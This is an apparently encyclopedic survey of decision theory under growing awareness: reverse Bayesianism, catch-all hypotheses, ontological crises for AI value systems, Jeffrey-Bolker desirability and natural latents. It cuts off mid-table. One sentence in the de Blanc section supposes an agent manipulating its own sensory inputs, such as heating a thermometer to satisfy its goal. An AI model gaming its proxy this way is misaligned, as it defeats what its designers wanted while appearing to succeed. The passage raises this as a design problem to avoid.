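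This simplification is harmless if the cook gives each small-world outcome the expected utility it would have in the grand world. But the cook can't do this for possibilities they have never considered. If the sixth egg is hard-boiled, it is neither good for an omelette nor rotten, and the small world has no state for it.

### Why ordinary updating cannot add a possibility

Suppose an agent gives X a probability of 0.6 and Y a probability of 0.4, and regards them as the only possibilities. Let Z be a third possibility that is incompatible with both. If the agent conditionalises on some evidence E, its new probability for Z is

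P(Z | E) = P(Z and E) / P(E).

X and Y already take up all the probability, so the numerator is zero for any E, and no evidence can give Z a positive probability.

An agent that has never thought of Z assigns it no probability, not even zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that an agent that gives Z zero probability is certain that Z is false and would bet everything it owns against Z. An unaware agent has no view about Z or its negation, and acts as if it gave no weight to either.

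In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two forms of awareness growth. Their example is someone deciding whether to visit a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. This person thinks the film will be either French or German and either a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities.

- In an *expansion*, the person realises that the film could also be a drama. There are now six possibilities, and the old list of genres was incomplete.
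- In a *refinement*, the person realises that the language could be easy or difficult to follow. Each old possibility divides into two, which makes eight.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for both cases. When awareness grows, the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. If P is the agent's probability function before the change and P⁺ the one after it, then for any two incompatible old possibilities A and B with positive probability,

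P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose the agent becomes aware of Z and gives it a probability of 0.2. The agent must then divide the remaining 0.8 between X and Y in the old ratio of 3 to 2.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| After | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.2 |

This rule reverses ordinary learning, which rules out possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If the agent later learns that Z is false, conditionalising returns the probability of X to 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and that of Y to 0.4. In a refinement, where the agent divides X into two versions, the probabilities of those versions must add up to 0.6.

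Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. They assume that the agent's ranking of lotteries with known probabilities doesn't depend on which acts it is considering, an axiom they call *invariant risk preferences*. The agent's utilities for familiar outcomes therefore stay fixed, so any change in how it bets after its awareness grows must come from a change in its beliefs. They also assume that growing awareness doesn't change the agent's preferences on the supposition that one of the old states is the true one. For example, if the agent was indifferent between winning $100 if X is true and a 60% chance of $100 before it thought of Z, it must still be indifferent on the supposition that Z is false. Its probability for X given that Z is false is therefore still 0.6.

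Schipper reports that in 2017 he and a colleague tested the axiom of invariant risk preferences by making people aware of additional outcomes in lotteries, and could not reject it. Karni and Vierø showed that reverse Bayesianism, their rule for revising beliefs as awareness grows, does not require expected utility. An agent with Allais's preferences can also follow the rule, as long as a single probability function represents its beliefs.

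The rule doesn't determine the probability of Z. The agent could give Z a probability of 0.01 or 0.9 and still keep X and Y in the ratio of 3 to 2. This can matter more than the ratio does. Suppose a gamble wins $10 if X is true, loses $10 if Y is true and loses $100 if Z is true. Before the agent thought of Z, the gamble was worth 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = $2. If Z has probability q, the gamble is worth

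2 · (1 − q) − 100q = 2 − 102q dollars,

so the agent should refuse it if q is above about 2%. The rule also doesn't determine how to divide the probability of X between its two versions in a refinement.

### When a new possibility is evidence about the old ones

Richard Bradley, who extended the rule to propositions in general, argues that finding one's categories too coarse is not in itself a reason to change one's opinion of them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that a new possibility can be relevant to how old ones compare. Suppose someone sees their partner enter a friend's house on an evening the partner claimed to be working late. They suspect an affair until another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, although neither possibility is new.

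Refinements can have the same effect. In the cinema example, suppose the filmgoer at first considers a thriller and a comedy equally likely. It then occurs to them that the film's language could be easy or difficult. They remember that the owner has simple tastes, so they give "easy" a probability of 0.8. They also think 70% of films in easy language are thrillers, compared with 30% of films in difficult language. Their probability for a thriller is now 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.62, so the ratio of thriller to comedy has risen from 1:1 to about 1.6:1.

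One could defend the rule by dividing the change into two steps. First the filmgoer's awareness grows and all the ratios stay the same, and then the probabilities shift in response to what the filmgoer knows about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial, because the filmgoer receives no new evidence between the steps that could prompt the shift. Another defence is that "the film is a thriller" expresses a different proposition once the filmgoer has thought about difficulty. But if every growth in awareness replaced all the old propositions, there would be no ratios to preserve and the rule would be empty.

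Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may hold in narrower settings, such as a choice among mutually exclusive scientific theories. They also propose a restricted version, which keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities only if the new possibility has no bearing on how they compare. A new possibility meets this condition if, for example, it is incompatible with both.

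Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, argues that the restricted version fails too, using a pair of cases with the same structure.

**The other tenant.** You are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as you are aware, "the singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" are equivalent, so each has a probability of 0.5. It then occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

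Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give "tails" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. You then realise that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead.

The original rule gives the new possibility zero probability in both cases. In the flat, the ratios of "tenant" to "landlord" and of "Bob" to "landlord" must both stay at 1 to 1. "Tenant", "landlord" and "Bob" therefore each keep a probability of 0.5, which leaves zero for the other tenant.

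The restricted rule gives a sensible answer in the flat example. The other tenant is incompatible with both Bob and the landlord, so those two must remain equally likely, but "tenant" can become more likely than "landlord". If you give the other tenant a probability of 0.2, Bob and the landlord get 0.4 each. But in the coin example, the rule also keeps "heads" and "lion" equally likely. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads gets 0.4 and tails, which covers both the lion and Stonehenge, gets 0.6, although you know the coin is fair. The probability of Stonehenge should come entirely from "lion".

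| | Landlord / heads | Bob / lion | Other tenant / Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Sensible answer in the flat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sensible answer for the coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The old probabilities and logical relations are the same in both cases, so no rule based on these alone can give both answers. We could get the right answer for the coin by describing it only in terms of heads and tails and treating the change as a refinement of "tails", but we would choose that description because we already know which ratio should stay the same.

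Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. Suppose the singer shouts, "Bob and I are your tenants!" You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the flat looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you have often stayed there and never heard of anyone else. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so your conscious probabilities don't explain the difference. Mahtani suggests that you may have had a probability for the other tenant all along. If so, ordinary conditionalisation could explain how your beliefs change when evidence brings this possibility to mind. This is plausible for tenants and coins, but Mahtani does not claim that it applies to radically new concepts.

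### Doubts about the prior itself

An agent that discovers a gap in its world model may reasonably doubt its old probabilities. Schipper represents this doubt by giving the agent a probability for each of several priors. The agent acts on the prior it considers most likely to be right.

Suppose the agent gives 90% probability to a prior on which X and Y are equally likely, and 10% to one on which X is twice as likely as Y. It uses the more probable prior, so it treats X and Y as equally likely. It then realises that X and Y can each occur in two versions, and has to extend both priors to cover them. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how to divide the old probabilities between the versions, so each prior can be extended in many ways. Suppose the agent spreads the 90% equally over ten extensions of the first prior, and puts the whole 10% on a single extension of the second. Each extension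 of the first prior now has 9%, so the agent switches to the extension of the second and treats X as twice as likely as Y. The ratio has changed even though the agent followed reverse Bayesianism both in extending every prior and in reassigning its confidence.

Schipper proposes this procedure as a generalisation of reverse Bayesianism, which it matches when the agent has no doubts about its prior. It lets an agent reverse an old opinion after having a new idea. But in this example the opinion changes only because the agent acts on the single most probable prior. If the agent averaged all the priors, its probability for X would be 0.9 · ½ + 0.1 · ⅔, or about 0.52, both before and after the new idea. The agent switches because it can extend the first prior in more ways, which doesn't seem to be a reason to trust that prior any less.

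### Leaving room for "something else"

An agent can avoid being certain that its list of possibilities is complete by adding a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of them is true. Many philosophers have objected that there is no principled way to choose its probability, because a scientist cannot judge how well the evidence fits theories that nobody has formulated.

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that this objection fails. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry collections. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is probably neither. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have turned out to be false has reason to expect that nobody has thought of the true theory yet. In each case the agent can judge the catch-all's probability without being able to describe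 what it covers.

De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. Someone with no training in physics may hear that the leading theories are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, and understand neither any better than "some other theory". If Bayesians had to exclude every hypothesis whose probability is hard to determine, they would lose many of the ones they most want to study.

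De Canson concludes that orthodox Bayesianism can represent every growth in awareness as a refinement. Suppose the recipient gives "novel" a probability of 0.48, "poetry" 0.32 and "something else" 0.2. If they then think of short stories, they might split the 0.2 into 0.15 for "short stories" and 0.05 for "something else". The other probabilities stay the same, and the set of possibilities as a whole never grows.

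This account also works for the coin. If you reserve some probability for tails without a lion, you can give Stonehenge a share of it without changing the probability of heads. But this only works if you reserved enough in advance. If you gave only 0.01 to a tails side without a lion, you can't give Stonehenge 0.2 unless you also get evidence for it. If you gave a tails side without a lion zero, conditionalisation can't raise that probability. De Canson shows that Bayesians can describe awareness growth, but this doesn't help an agent that confidently left out a possibility. The catch-all could also have a range of probabilities, as in a set of priors, which de Canson thinks is worth exploring.

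### Planning for surprises

An agent can expect to discover new possibilities without knowing what they will be. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of solar radiation management, a proposed technique for cooling the planet. Even its supporters admit that we can't yet predict all the consequences of using it worldwide, and judging by earlier technologies, some would probably surprise us.

To use a catch-all in a decision, the agent needs a utility for it as well as a probability. In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended their theory to agents that know they may be unaware of some possibilities. They added a placeholder outcome, x, which stands for anything the agent cannot yet describe, and gave it a utility.

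Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in an experimental paper also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, illustrate the theory with a drug company choosing between two research programmes. The company can describe two outcomes for each programme, a treatment for a particular disease or failure. A state specifies the outcomes of both programmes, so there are 2² = 4 describable states, and 3² = 9 in total if each programme could also yield x, an outcome the company cannot yet describe. If the company realises that its research might treat another disease, there are nine describable states and 4² = 16 in total. The ratios between the probabilities of the four original states stay the same, but the probability of further surprises can change. It may fall because there is less left to discover, or rise because the discovery shows the company how much it has been missing.

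Suppose success has a utility of 1, failure has a utility of 0, and x, the placeholder for outcomes the company can't describe, has a utility of v. A familiar programme has a 60% chance of success and no chance of x, so its expected utility is 0.60. A novel programme has a 55% chance of success, a 25% chance of failure and a 20% chance of x, so its expected utility is 0.55 + 0.2v. The company should choose the novel programme if v is above 0.25. A hopeful company may therefore choose it and a fearful one refuse it, even if they agree on all the probabilities. It is hard to say which is right, because x covers both a cure for some other disease and a lethal side effect. Once the company can describe a new outcome, it also has to decide what that outcome is worth.

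An agent can face a sure loss if it expects to think of new possibilities but doesn't allow for them in its present beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson use a Dutch book argument to defend *Awareness Reflection*, the principle that an agent's present beliefs should match what it expects to believe after any growth in awareness it anticipates. Suppose the agent gives X a probability of 0.6, but is sure that by tomorrow it will have thought of another possibility and will give X only 0.48. A dealer can sell it a ticket that pays $100 if X is true for $60 today, and buy the ticket back for $48 tomorrow. The agent loses $12 whether or not X is true. It can avoid this loss by giving X 0.48 now and reserving 0.2 for possibilities it has not yet thought of.

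An agent surprised by the new possibility may make the same two trades and lose the same $12. This isn't a money pump, because the agent could not have foreseen that it would want to sell at a lower price. As with the offers the lawyer did not foresee, the agent loses because of what it didn't know.

### Do people keep the ratios?

Becker and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people follow reverse Bayesianism. In the first, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 balls worth 190. They estimated the probability of each prize and named a price at which they would sell a draw from the urn. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, revealed a ball with a new prize, and emptied the second urn into the first. The new prize was 15 or 375 tokens, depending on the group. The participants then gave new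 estimates and a new price.

The second urn held 15 balls, so the true probabilities of the old prizes fell from 60% and 40% to 48% and 32%, the same change as for X and Y above. The experimenters had told about half the participants that the original urn contained only two prizes, and warned the rest that they might add new prizes.

The average ratio between the participants' estimates for the old prizes changed by less than 0.04 in each of the four groups. But only 68 of the 343 participants whose ratios could be compared kept exactly the same ratio. In three groups the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. In the fourth, where the experimenters had given a warning and the new prize was high, 61 participants raised the ratio and 29 lowered it, which is a statistically significant departure from the rule. So the rule describes the group averages much better than it describes most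 individuals.

Before the second urn appeared, 327 of the 344 participants gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to 100%, which left no room for any other prize. They included 182 of the 193 who had received a warning. Yet those who had been warned asked for a higher price, about 137 tokens on average compared with 110 for the others. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope about unknown prizes, although they note that people often ask more for a gamble when its chances are less certain.

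In the second experiment, 174 people at the University of Warwick drew marbles from virtual urns of 100 marbles in two, three or four colours. After each of 30 draws, they estimated how many marbles were of each colour they had seen and how many were of other colours. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found that none of the nine average ratios they tested changed significantly when a new colour appeared. About a third of the participants still expected further colours after the last draw.

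These participants had an explicit catch-all, so we can also see how they divided it when a new colour appeared. Their estimates for the new colour and for the colours still unseen added up to between 1.2 and 2.3 times their earlier estimate for unseen colours. Simply splitting the catch-all would have left the total unchanged. Some increase is reasonable, because drawing a new colour is evidence that the urn contains it. But the increase was greater for colours that appeared later, when there should have been less to learn, so Becker and colleagues attribute much of it to a known bias, the tendency to give a possibility more probability when considering its parts separately.

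In both experiments, the new possibility didn't affect how the old ones compared. Adding balls with a new prize doesn't change the numbers of the other balls, so keeping the ratio was clearly correct. The results suggest that people can roughly follow the rule where it applies, but don't show what they would do in cases like the surprise party or the coin, where critics of the rule think it fails.

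### Starting without a list of states

Savage began with a list of states and outcomes, and Karni and Vierø built states from a list of acts and outcomes. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Lawrence Blume, David Easley and Joseph Halpern take neither states nor outcomes as given. They represent each option as a simple program described in the agent's own language, such as "if it rains, take the bus; otherwise, walk". The agent only has to rank these programs.

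Their main axiom, *cancellation*, implies that the agent is indifferent between programs it recognises as equivalent. It must value "if it doesn't rain, walk; otherwise, take the bus" as highly as the program above, because both lead to the same action in any weather. Blume, Easley and Halpern prove that if an agent's ranking is complete and satisfies their axioms, the agent maximises expected utility for some set of states, set of outcomes, probability function and utility function. The states and outcomes are therefore part of the description of the agent, as its probabilities and utilities are in Savage's theory.

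The theory can describe an agent that doesn't recognise that two programs are equivalent. For example, a patient may prefer an operation that 90% of people survive to one that 10% of people die from. The theory can represent this by including states in which the two descriptions are not equivalent, much as Lipman's theory includes logically impossible states.

An agent that has never thought of hard-boiled eggs has no programs that mention them, so it needs no placeholder for what it has missed. When it learns the concept, it can form new programs and rank those too, and the theorem then provides a new set of states. But the theorem describes the agent's preferences at one time and doesn't connect the new states and probabilities with the old ones, so the agent needs a further principle to decide how much of its earlier opinion to keep.

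## When the things an agent values are missing from its new world model

An agent that thinks of a new possibility can keep the utilities of the outcomes it already knew. If it replaces its whole description of the world, it may not be able to keep any of them, because a utility function assigns values only to outcomes in the description it was defined on.

Suppose a collector gives a ring a utility of 1 if it is jade and 0 if it isn't. She then learns that people use the name "jade" for two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite. Her new description has three outcomes (nephrite, jadeite and neither), and her old function has no entry for either mineral. She could value both at 1 or care about only one of them, and the old function doesn't determine which.

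Sometimes an object in the agent's old model has no counterpart in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The agent can't plan until it has decided what its goal means in the new model.

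One option is to define utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because inputs are only a proxy for the changes we want the agent to make, and the agent may manipulate them. An agent that values a thermometer reading, for example, could heat the thermometer.

### Mapping the new model onto the old one

De Blanc's own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state that depends, with some randomness, on the previous state and the action. That state determines the probability of each observation. The old and new models must have the same actions and observations.

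The method looks for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then an average of old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · U_old(o).

Another map runs from old states to new ones. To test a pair of maps, we translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that prediction back. It should match the new model's direct prediction. We repeat the test in the opposite direction, and also check that each state leads to the same observations as its translation. We measure each mismatch by relative entropy and choose the pair of maps with the smallest total.

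Suppose the old model has two rooms, Left and Right, and a single action that moves the agent to the other room. A lamp is on 90% of the time in Left and 10% of the time in Right. The agent gives Left a utility of 1 and Right a utility of 0. Its new model also has two states, a and b, and the action moves the agent between them, but the lamp is on 80% of the time in a and 20% of the time in b.

| Map | Mismatch in movement | Mismatch in observations | Utility of a | Utility of b |
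|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to Left, b to Right | 0 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |
| a to Right, b to Left | 0 | 5.02 | 0 | 1 |

The method sends a to Left, as we would expect, and the agent now tries to be in a.

Now suppose the lamp is on half the time in every state of both models. Both maps then have a mismatch of zero, but the agent would seek a under one and b under the other. The names of the states can't break the tie, since de Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models. Mapping each new state to Left or Right with equal probability would make the agent indifferent between a and b. But the method excludes this map, which has a mismatch of 2.77 because it no longer predicts where the action leads.

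The tie can matter a lot. If an original painting hangs in Left and a perfect copy in Right, a person may care which room they are in even though they could never tell which one it is. The method can locate the original in the new model only if the two rooms behave differently.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells, then discovers that it has five. The agent can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A search from random starting points found several pairs of maps that no small change would improve. The best pair in ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and sent the new middle cell to each of the two old interior cells with probability about ½. An agent whose goal was to stand at the right end therefore keeps that goal.

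The result is less convincing for other goals. If the agent had valued only the second cell from the left, the same map would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. But an agent that wanted to be next to the left end has no obvious reason to value the middle cell half as much. The total mismatch also gives every state and action equal weight, so predictions about cells the agent never enters count as much as predictions about its usual surroundings. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

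### Utility without complete worlds

Abram Demski, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), objects to defining utility over complete descriptions of the world in the first place. He attacks a view with three tenets:

1. The possibilities an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, complete physical configurations of the universe.
2. The agent's preferences come from a function that gives each of these worlds a number.
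3. A computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

On this view, an agent that cares about beauty needs a function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks, and may need another if physicists' theories replace quarks with something else. Once the agent knows all the physical facts about a world, it can be unsure how good that world is only if it hasn't finished the calculation.

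Requiring that a computer can calculate utility rules out some preferences that are easy to understand. Demski imagines an agent that gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can write a world as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 on each day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. Given the string of all zeros, a program that calculated this utility would have to return −10 after reading a finite number of days, say a thousand. But it would then also return −10 for a world in which the agent first presses the button on day 1,001, which is worth 10. So no program can calculate this utility function.

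Demski's alternative is the theory that Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It attaches both probability and desirability to propositions, such as "it rains" or "I go for a walk". If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are incompatible ways for p to be true, and cover all the ways it could be true, then

Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p).

Suppose a dry walk has a desirability of 10 and a wet one −5, and the probability of rain, given that the agent goes for a walk, is 20%. The walk then has a desirability of 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 5 = 7. We could divide "dry walk" further, according to whether the agent meets a friend, and the probability-weighted average of the two parts' desirabilities would have to be 10. The theory assumes that every proposition can be divided in this way, if only by how some further coin would land, so there are no complete worlds from which all the other values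 derive.

The agent with the button can now evaluate its situation without calculating the utility of an infinite string. Suppose it assigns probability ¼ to pressing the button on day 1, ⅛ to day 2, and so on, which leaves ½ for never pressing it. After n days without a press, its probability of ever pressing the button is 1/(2ⁿ + 1). After three days this is 1/9, so waiting has a desirability of 10 · 1/9 − 10 · 8/9, or about −7.8. Pressing the button has a desirability of 10, so the agent presses it.

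Bolker's representation theorem keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, and replaces independence with *averaging*, which says that if p and q are incompatible, "p or q" ranks no higher than the better of them and no lower than the worse. The theorem also requires *impartiality*. Suppose the agent is indifferent between p and q, and remains indifferent when we add the same better alternative to each. It must then consider p and q equally probable, so adding any other alternative to both should leave it indifferent too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey admitted that he included this axiom because the theorem needed it.

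The theory also avoids Savage's impossible acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which defends the theory, stresses that the agent ranks only propositions it can entertain and considers possible, including propositions about itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record Isaac Levi's objection that an agent cannot sensibly assign probabilities to its own acts. James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz dispute this objection.

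### What the alternative leaves open

Preferences over propositions don't reveal a single probability function. Suppose tomorrow will be either fine or wet, and compare two descriptions of the same agent:

| | Probability | Desirability | Other probability | Other desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Wet | 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.4 | −1 |

We get the second description by multiplying the probability of each proposition p by 1 + Des(p)/2 and dividing its desirability by the same number. This preserves the ranking of every proposition, however finely we divide the weather, as long as all desirabilities stay above −2 by some margin. We therefore can't tell from the agent's preferences which weather it thinks more likely. Joyce would add conditions on the agent's beliefs to settle this, and Richard Bradley would have the agent rank conditional propositions ("if it rains,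 …") as well.

The theory also gives only limited help with a change of world model. Suppose the collector still gives "the ring is jade" a desirability of 1, and thinks that 70% of jade is nephrite. Her values for nephrite and jadeite must then satisfy

0.7 · Des(nephrite) + 0.3 · Des(jadeite) = 1.

Values of 1 and 1 satisfy this equation, but so do 0.4 and 2.4. If she decides that only nephrite matters, she can also revise the value of jade. If an old concept doesn't correspond to any combination of new propositions, she has no equation to use.

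A later reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* makes a similar complaint, arguing that a full solution would specify the language of the propositions and how their desirabilities change with evidence. The reviewer also doubts that expectations are much easier to calculate than utilities. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can simulate this process day by day, but no program can calculate the probability that the button ever goes down. The reviewer cites infra-Bayesian physicalism as a rival approach that addresses changes of world model and keeps a utility function, but uses a different kind of expectation.

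Demski prefers to base the agent's expectations on logical induction, but this doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether the agent will ever press the button. If each day's delay brought some benefit, the agent could put off pressing it forever while believing it would press it eventually. He has also conceded that he set up a "false dichotomy", because someone can give up complete worlds and still want a utility function that a computer can calculate.

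### Outcomes the agent cannot yet value

An agent may be able to name an outcome but not assign it a value. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this happens in many major decisions, such as whether to have a child. Someone who has never been a parent can't know what it will be like for them, and Paul doubts that they can learn this from other people's reports. If the experience matters to their choice, they have no value to put into the expected utility formula, so decision theory cannot guide them.

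Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept that such experiences reveal something new but deny that they make rational choice impossible. In their view, the prospective parent expects to grow in awareness. The parent may discover a kind of tiredness they had never imagined, or realise that their child's sociability affects how much they enjoy other people's company. The parent's decision table should therefore include a catch-all for possibilities they can't yet describe.

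To value the catch-all, they should ask how someone exactly like them, but more aware, would value it. If v is the agent's present value for an outcome o, and each vᵢ⁺ is a value function it might have once its awareness has grown, then

v(o) = Σᵢ P(vᵢ⁺) · vᵢ⁺(o).

Suppose remaining childless has a value of 2 whatever happens, and parenthood has the following values:

| | Goes smoothly | Is a struggle | Something not yet imagined |
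|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Value of parenthood | 10 | −5 | ? |

The agent thinks that, once it is more aware, it would value the last outcome at 20 with probability 0.3 and at −10 with probability 0.7. It therefore values that outcome now at 6 − 7 = −1, and parenthood is worth 5 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 3.3. The agent doesn't need to be confident of the −1, since parenthood remains better as long as this value is above −7.5.

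The formula assumes the agent is sure its awareness will grow, expects no other personal change and doesn't mind which values it ends up with. It also assumes the agent's probabilities for the three columns won't change. If they might, the agent has to consider values and probabilities together. Suppose it would give the last column a probability of 0.34 if it came to value that outcome at 20, and 0.14 if it came to value it at −10. The average probability is still 0.2, but the column now contributes 0.3 · 20 · 0.34 − 0.7 · 10 · 0.14 = 1.06 instead of −0.2.

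Steele and Stefánsson suggest that an agent could arrive at the 0.3 and 0.7 by observing similar people who have had the experience and recalling how surprises turned out in similar decisions. For example, unexpected effects of interventions in the environment may usually be bad, while surprises after a change of career may be mixed. This approach seems reasonable for someone choosing a career, but it relies on the kind of evidence that Paul considers inadequate for experiences unlike any the person has had.

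Parenthood may also change what a person fundamentally cares about. Steele and Stefánsson propose that the agent defer only to future selves it considers more enlightened. But someone who values independence now may see a devoted parent's priorities as distorted, then see their old priorities as shallow after becoming a parent. The agent has to decide which self is more enlightened before it can use the formula.

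### Agreements between agents with different models

Two agents can face a version of the collector's problem when they make an agreement. Suppose the collector orders a jade ring from a dealer whose model doesn't distinguish jadeite from nephrite. If she wants jadeite, the dealer may deliver nephrite in good faith. A bet that the ring is jade has the same problem, because they could agree on every test result and still disagree about who had won. They could define the terms by the stone's density instead, which both can measure, but each would still have to work out how density relates to what they value.

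Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when such a translation is certain to exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain the same observations with different hidden variables, as a physicist might use temperature to explain why two thermometers agree. Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. They make two assumptions:

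- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of two observations, X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's hidden variable accounts for the whole connection between the observations. Once the agent knows its value, learning X₁ tells it nothing more about X₂.

Alice can then be sure of a translation, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if her variable also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that either observation alone determines it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*.

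Suppose a factory makes gloves in pairs, either both red or both blue, and each glove has a 10% chance of a fault, independently of the other. X₁ is the colour and condition of the left glove, and X₂ those of the right. Alice's hidden variable is the colour of the pair, which she could learn from either glove. Bob's is a code that records the colour and whether the left glove is faulty. Anyone who knows Bob's code can work out Alice's variable, but not the reverse, because the colour doesn't reveal whether the left glove is faulty.

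Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's variable has to explain why the gloves match. If it left the colour open, he could still learn the right glove's colour by looking at the left one, which violates mediation. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob could use the left glove itself as his variable. This satisfies mediation, since once he knows everything about that glove, he can learn nothing more about the other by looking at it again. Alice's variable must be a function of whatever Bob uses, so the left glove must determine it, and by the same argument so must the right. If both agents use natural latents, each can translate the other's.

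The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000, and every possible bias is equally likely. The two batches usually have the same majority, so the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about three percentage points of 50%. The theorem guarantees that any variable that fully explains the connection between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

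### Do real concepts qualify?

Many variables don't meet these conditions exactly. Suppose half of all patients have a fever, half have a cough, and 80% have both or neither. Redundancy requires a variable that can be determined with certainty from whether a patient has a fever, and also from whether they have a cough. Here, only a variable with the same value for every patient would satisfy that, and it couldn't explain why the symptoms tend to occur together. Two doctors could explain the pattern with different illnesses, and neither could be sure of translating the other's diagnosis.

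Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and that the interesting ones are usually approximate. Their main example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable part of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed states of distant parts are nearly independent.

Other concepts satisfy the conditions only in a coarser form. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a cold room where the temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, either one reveals whether the room is above or below that point, but not the exact temperature. Whether the room is above or below that point is therefore approximately a natural latent, but the exact temperature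 is not one in the strict sense.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a coarser variable of this kind always exists when a noisy one approximately satisfies weaker versions of the conditions. They announced a proof in 2025 but later found that one step was invalid. In August 2026 they published what they describe as a new proof.

Under the agreement condition, Alice and Bob give X₁ the same probabilities. A natural latent is a function of X₁, so they also agree on the odds of any bet about the latent. They can still bet on how the latent relates to something else. For example, they may agree that half the pairs are red but disagree about whether red pairs will sell for more. They can also bargain over the latent if they value it differently. But the theorem doesn't identify which of their words refer to natural latents.

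Alice and Bob can also be the same agent before and after it changes its model. If the agent values a natural latent, that latent can be determined from any later model that makes the same predictions about the two observations and fully explains the connection between them. De Blanc's agent could therefore keep its goal of maintaining a certain temperature, at least approximately, even if its quantum model doesn't include atoms. Someone who values an original painting over a perfect copy has no such guarantee, because no observation reveals which is which.

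## Agents for whom several assumptions fail together

The would-be lawyer cannot rank the careers open to her, though she may know her chances in each. Someone betting on Ellsberg's urn knows that $100 is better than nothing, but doesn't know the chances. Many choices combine both problems. For example, a patient considering an operation may have no definite probability that it will work and no settled view of how bad the side effects would be.

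### Pairs of beliefs and values

We can represent such an agent by a set S of pairs, each containing a probability function P and a utility function u. For any acts A and B,

A ≽ B if and only if Σₛ P(s) · u(A(s)) ≥ Σₛ P(s) · u(B(s)) for every pair (P, u) in S.

If every pair has the same P, this is the multi-utility representation. If every pair has the same u, it is Bewley's unanimity rule.

Suppose Mia and Tom are choosing between two tickets at a charity event and will share whatever they win. Both give a beach holiday a utility of 1 and no prize a utility of 0, but they disagree about the utility of a skiing holiday and about whether the home team will win tonight's match. One ticket gives them the skiing holiday if the home team wins. The other is a raffle ticket with a 15% chance of the beach holiday.

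| | Probability that the home team wins | Utility of skiing | Value of the ski ticket | Value of the raffle ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
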